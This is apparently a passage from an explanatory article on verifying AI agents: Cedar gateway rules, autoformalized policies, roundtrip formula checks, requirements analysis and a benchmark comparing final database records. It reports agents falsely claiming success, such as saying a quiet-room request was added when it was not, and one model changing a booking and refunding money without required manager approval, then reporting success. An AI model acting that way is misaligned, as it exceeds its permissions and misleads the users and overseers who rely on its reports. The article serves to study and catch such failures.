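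If a policy has an earlier version, comparing the two comes closer to testing the intention. In another AWS example, somebody edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though an extra condition looks stricter. Cedar Analysis labels the new version "more permissive", which would alert an administrator who meant to tighten the rule.

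AWS reports that the analysis makes the generated rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

#### What a rule can see

A rule is only as reliable as the facts it is given. In the discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter, but the model fills in the quantity and the product types. A rule that required `managerApproved == true` would offer no protection if the agent supplied that value.

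Cedar also evaluates each call separately. A limit of $500 per refund permits two refunds of $400 for the same order, unless the application passes the running total to the rule. Amazon has since added a second language, Dogwood, for such cases. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a copy of an AWS post, describes translating English into Dogwood rules, which can also restrict the order of an agent's actions. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), policies can now also screen the inputs and outputs of tool calls for hostile instructions and sensitive data.

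### A hospital policy in Cedar

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a whole policy document. They tested this on MedAgentBench, where agents look up and enter data in simulated medical records. For *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026), another team had written an 88-rule safety policy for this benchmark with help from GPT-5.2 and programmed 23 of the rules by hand.

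Mondl and colleagues gave the policy, the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote Cedar rules. Cedar's own tools checked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the rules matched the text. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 turn some restrictions from the other team's program code into Cedar, because the policy text didn't contain them.

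They then replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. The agents had used three versions of the tools. In the adversarial runs, the prompts were written to make the agent break the policy.

| Recorded runs | All runs blocked | Runs with an attempt to write data blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, purpose-built tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
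| Ordinary, the same with hand-programmed rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial, plain web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, purpose-built tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial, the same with hand-programmed rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-programmed ones. But the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which an agent tried to write something. A single rule that forbade all writing would have blocked all 259, so a high rate could come from either good coverage or excessive strictness. The test has what AutoCedar calls ceilings, which limit what the rules may allow, but no floors, which specify what they must allow.

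The rules may disrupt ordinary work less in live use than in the recordings. The two rules that blocked the most calls, 416 each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. A live agent whose call was blocked could ask for confirmation and try again, which isn't possible in a recording. The researchers set out to measure coverage, not usefulness, and they warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way.

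#### Where the meaning changed

The published Cedar code shows several differences between the policy and the rules.

| Policy | Enforced rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only what is needed | No query may request more than 50 results | 50 unneeded records pass, and 60 needed ones don't |
| Confirm whether a duplicate entry is intended | No duplicate entries | An intended repeat can't go through |
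| Mark an order urgent only if the user asks | The user's messages must contain a word such as "urgent" or "rush" | "This isn't urgent" might count as a request |

A solver can't find the fault in the last row because it analyzes only the Cedar rules. Ordinary program code searches the messages and passes Cedar a single true-or-false value. Many of the other rules also depend on such values, including those on confirmation, backdating and duplicates.

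Two of the rules may also conflict. One forbids the priority "stat", meaning immediately, unless the user has asked for urgency. Another, which refused 280 calls, requires that priority on every service request, judging by its name. If so, no routine order could satisfy both. A check for contradictions might not flag this, because urgent orders could still satisfy both rules.

Other parts of the policy have no rule. According to the comments in the code, the policy has 56 points, and the rules draw on 17 of them. Four of the policy's eight sections have no rules. Enforcing points such as "do not assume missing details" would require software that judges free text. The rule set permits every call that it doesn't specifically forbid, so the software allows whatever a missing rule should have stopped. AgentCore's gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, so a missing rule there blocks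 work and somebody is likely to notice.

### Comparing two translations of the same rule

Mondl and colleagues relied on a model to judge whether the rules matched the text. A solver can do part of this check, even without a reference. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translates a rule into a logical formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Each translation is a separate call, without access to the earlier steps. The solver Z3 then determines whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

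Take this constructed traffic rule: "Drivers must stop for a school bus with its signals on, unless it is on the other side of a divided road." Let b mean that there is a bus with its signals on, d that it is across a divided road, and s that the driver stops. Suppose the two formulas are:

- First: (b ∧ ¬d) → s
- Second: b → s

The arrow means "if … then". The solver finds that the formulas differ when b and d are true and s is false, which describes a driver who passes a bus on the far side of a divided road. The first formula allows this and the second doesn't, so a translation step must have lost the exception.

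When the formulas differ, a language model reads all four texts and identifies the first step that went wrong. The system then repeats that step and the ones after it, up to three times. The researchers tested the system on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code.

| Rules | Translating model | Equivalent before repair | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
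|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

The rise doesn't mean that the formulas became more accurate by the same amount. Only the first formula would be used in practice, and the other two steps exist to check it. When Claude handled the traffic rules, it traced only a quarter of the faults to the first formula, so most of its repairs changed the checking steps and left that formula as it was.

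A small review suggests the same. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules, without seeing the solver's verdicts.

| Solver's verdict | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (14 rules) | 13 | 1 |
| Different (11 rules) | 8 | 3 |

The check flagged three of the four flawed formulas, but eight of its 11 warnings were false alarms. With so few rules, these proportions are only a rough guide.

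#### A condition that disappears at the first step

If the first formula leaves out the exception for divided roads, the English made from it does too, and so does the second formula. The solver then reports that the two formulas are equivalent, even though both contain the same mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Google's round-trip check for SQL has a better chance of catching these errors, because it compares the back-translation with the user's original question. The Texas method uses the original text only after the formulas disagree. Combining the two would cover more errors, and the Texas researchers suggest adding a language-model check to the loop. They later ran a similar check with a small model that detects contradictions between texts. It classed the back-translation as unrelated or contradictory to the original for about 16 per cent of the rules that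 passed and 29 per cent of those that failed, though the model is unreliable on legal language.

No method of repair worked on 26 rules. Some required a concept that the fixed vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, a limit that depended on another quantity, or an exception that became its opposite when translated back from English. Instructions for agents contain many exceptions and conditional limits, so they would probably cause the same problems.

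### Questions before the code

A faithful translation doesn't help if the instructions contradict each other. Amazon's coding tool Kiro has an agent write software from a requirements document. Since May 2026, Kiro can check that document for problems before the agent starts designing or coding. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), language models rewrite the requirements as testable criteria, the system translates the criteria into formal logic, and a solver examines the result.

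Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, a page of the tool's manual, explains that the analysis covers the whole set of requirements, since two of them can each make sense and still be impossible to satisfy together. In a constructed example, a photo service has these requirements:

1. Users can delete any photo they uploaded.
2. Nobody can delete a photo from a published album.

The solver can look for a photo to which both requirements apply. It finds one that the user uploaded and that is in a published album. Deleting this photo must succeed under the first requirement and fail under the second. Without this check, the coding agent would have to choose between them, and its choice might stay hidden in the code.

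The analysis also looks for ambiguous criteria and for cases that no requirement covers. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, each finding becomes a question with two options. The user picks one or lets a language model choose. AutoCedar also has people settle conflicts before any policy exists. In Kiro, however, a user who lets the model choose gets a consistent document that may not reflect what anyone wanted. The two options can also leave out the right one. For example, the photo service might want to allow the deletion after a 30-day notice.

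### Checking the records that an agent leaves

Rules at the gateway limit what an agent may do, but they don't show whether it did what the user asked. Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests whether it did by comparing the state of the database after the agent's work with the expected state.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. The conversation looks successful, and the traveller finds out at check-in that the request was never added.

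The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent gets a written company policy and a set of tools, and a second model plays a cooperative user who answers questions. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records. The test compares the final records with the expected ones, regardless of the order of the agent's steps, so it also detects changes that nobody requested. In 30 tasks, a model also checks the agent's last message for content such as a warning that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

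#### How often agents fail

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at every task, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5 did best of the paper's 18 models, failing 33.5 per cent of its attempts. A later run reported in Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* put Claude Opus 5.5 at 32.8 per cent. A failure rate of about a third is therefore typical only of the best models. GPT-6 Astra failed 41.7 per cent of its attempts, and 12 models together failed 65.6 per cent (79,853 of 121,680).

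Li and colleagues then asked how many of those 79,853 failures would look like successes to someone who saw only the conversation and the tool calls.

| Signs of success | Share of failed attempts that show them |
|---|---|
| The agent signals that it has finished and asks nothing further | 84.9% |
| It has also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contains no explicit error | 67.2% |

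Used as a verifier, the strictest of these three tests wrongly accepts 67 per cent of failed attempts. Failures that looked complete made up about 44 per cent of all attempts by the 12 models. Of all failed attempts, 78 per cent left a wrong value in some field, 43 per cent made an unwanted change and 25 per cent left out a required change, with many making more than one of these errors.

Reading the log more closely would expose some of these failures, because in most failed runs an earlier tool call or lookup had gone wrong and the agent hadn't recovered. But Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per attempt across all attempts, including successful ones, so a verifier that rejected every run with an error would also reject successful runs.

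#### Failures that repeat

Repeating a task exposes only the failures that don't happen every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 241 tasks and failed all 20 on another 106, which account for 62 per cent of its failures. At least 75 of those 106 tasks can be solved, because another model, Kimi-K3, failed every attempt on only 31 tasks overall.

A perfect record on a task doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If a system succeeds in all of 20 independent attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

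#### What the final records leave out

In 477 of the 507 tasks, the check of the final records doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that changes the booking correctly but describes the change wrongly can still pass. Li and colleagues also left out tasks with several acceptable outcomes, although such tasks are common in real work.

Checks can also be used to reward a model during training. In one task, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval under company policy. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and reported success. After training on other tasks with the same type of check, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. As Microsoft notes, this kind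 of reward covers only what the checks require, so if a check is missing, the training has the same gap.

### What carries over from access policies to agents

A schema describes every possible request under an access policy, and a solver can examine all of them. A tool call has the same form, with a user, an action and some values, so approved conditions, floors, ceilings and counterexamples also work for the rules at a gateway. Asking a reviewer about a refund of exactly $500 is as useful as asking about the guest who downloads an album under embargo.

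A task such as "sort out this customer's complaint" has no such list of possibilities. An agent can take any number of steps, and no usable formula describes which ones the model will choose, so no solver can prove that the agent won't fail, although tests can find failures.

Approved statements can still help if they describe the result instead of the agent's behaviour. For the quiet room, they might look like this:

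| Type | Statement |
|---|---|
| Floor | The booking lists the request for a quiet room |
| Floor | The support ticket is closed with the right outcome |
| Ceiling | Nothing changes except this booking's special requests and this ticket |

An ordinary program can check the records from before and after the task against these statements. It doesn't require one exact final state, so it could accept several good outcomes. On a live system, it would have to separate the agent's changes from changes other people make at the same time. When a statement fails, the statement and the record that breaks it give the agent something specific to repair, as a counterexample does for a policy.

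The gateway and the final check catch different errors. The gateway can stop an agent from changing a suite without approval, but it can't make the agent record a request for a quiet room. The final check finds the empty field, but it runs too late to stop an email or payment the agent has already sent.

Both depend on what the system records. If the booking system has no field for a manager's approval, neither can distinguish an approved change from an unapproved one, just as AutoCedar's solver can't distinguish two bands' drummers when the schema stores only a role. Many tasks, such as summarising a contract or advising a customer, produce free text, and no database field shows whether that text is right.
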